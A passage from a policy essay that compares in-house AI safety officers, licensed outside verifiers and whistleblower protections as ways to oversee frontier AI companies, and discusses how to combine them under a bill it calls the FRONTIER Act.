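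There is a good case that whistleblower laws or outside auditors could do the job instead. An officer on the company's payroll will always have some reason to hold back, and the record of such officers is mixed. Many DPOs lack the time to do the job, and the best study of banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer found no gain in safety. A company can also point to its officer as proof that it takes safety seriously, whether or not it listens to her. An outside verifier with full access could do much of the same work, and the government could act on the verifier's findings.

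Fathom adds that verifiers would compete with one another and have to improve their methods or lose their licences. An officer has no competitor, and if she is bad at her job, it may take a disaster for anyone to find out. (Competition could also push verifiers to be lenient, since the companies choose them.)

This case is strongest for the worst dangers, where someone with the government's powers should be able to step in. It is weaker for ordinary objections, such as a complaint about a badly designed test, which would not justify an emergency order. The bill's thresholds also leave a gap, because a company that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would get a yearly audit but no verifier.

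Outsiders also need insiders to tell them where to look. In the example, an engineer might tell the safety officer that the company had tested the wrong version. The officer would delay the release and tell the verifier which tests to repeat, and the verifier would report the result to the government if the board ignored it. A whistleblower law would protect the engineer and let her report the problem elsewhere if the officer ignored her.

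The main risk of combining the three is that each will leave the problem to the others. The engineer may assume that the officer already knows, the officer may assume that the verifier will catch it, and the verifier may rely on the officer's figures. A law could reduce this risk by giving each a separate duty. For instance, it could require the verifier to repeat some of the company's tests itself.

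The whistleblower law would be the cheapest of the three and would make the other two work better. But it could not stop a release that is only days away. An embedded evaluator with the power to call in the government might, though the chief executive could try to have her replaced, much as with an internal officer. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Facebook limits the company's power to replace its outside assessor. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for verifiers, but lawmakers could add one in about a sentence.
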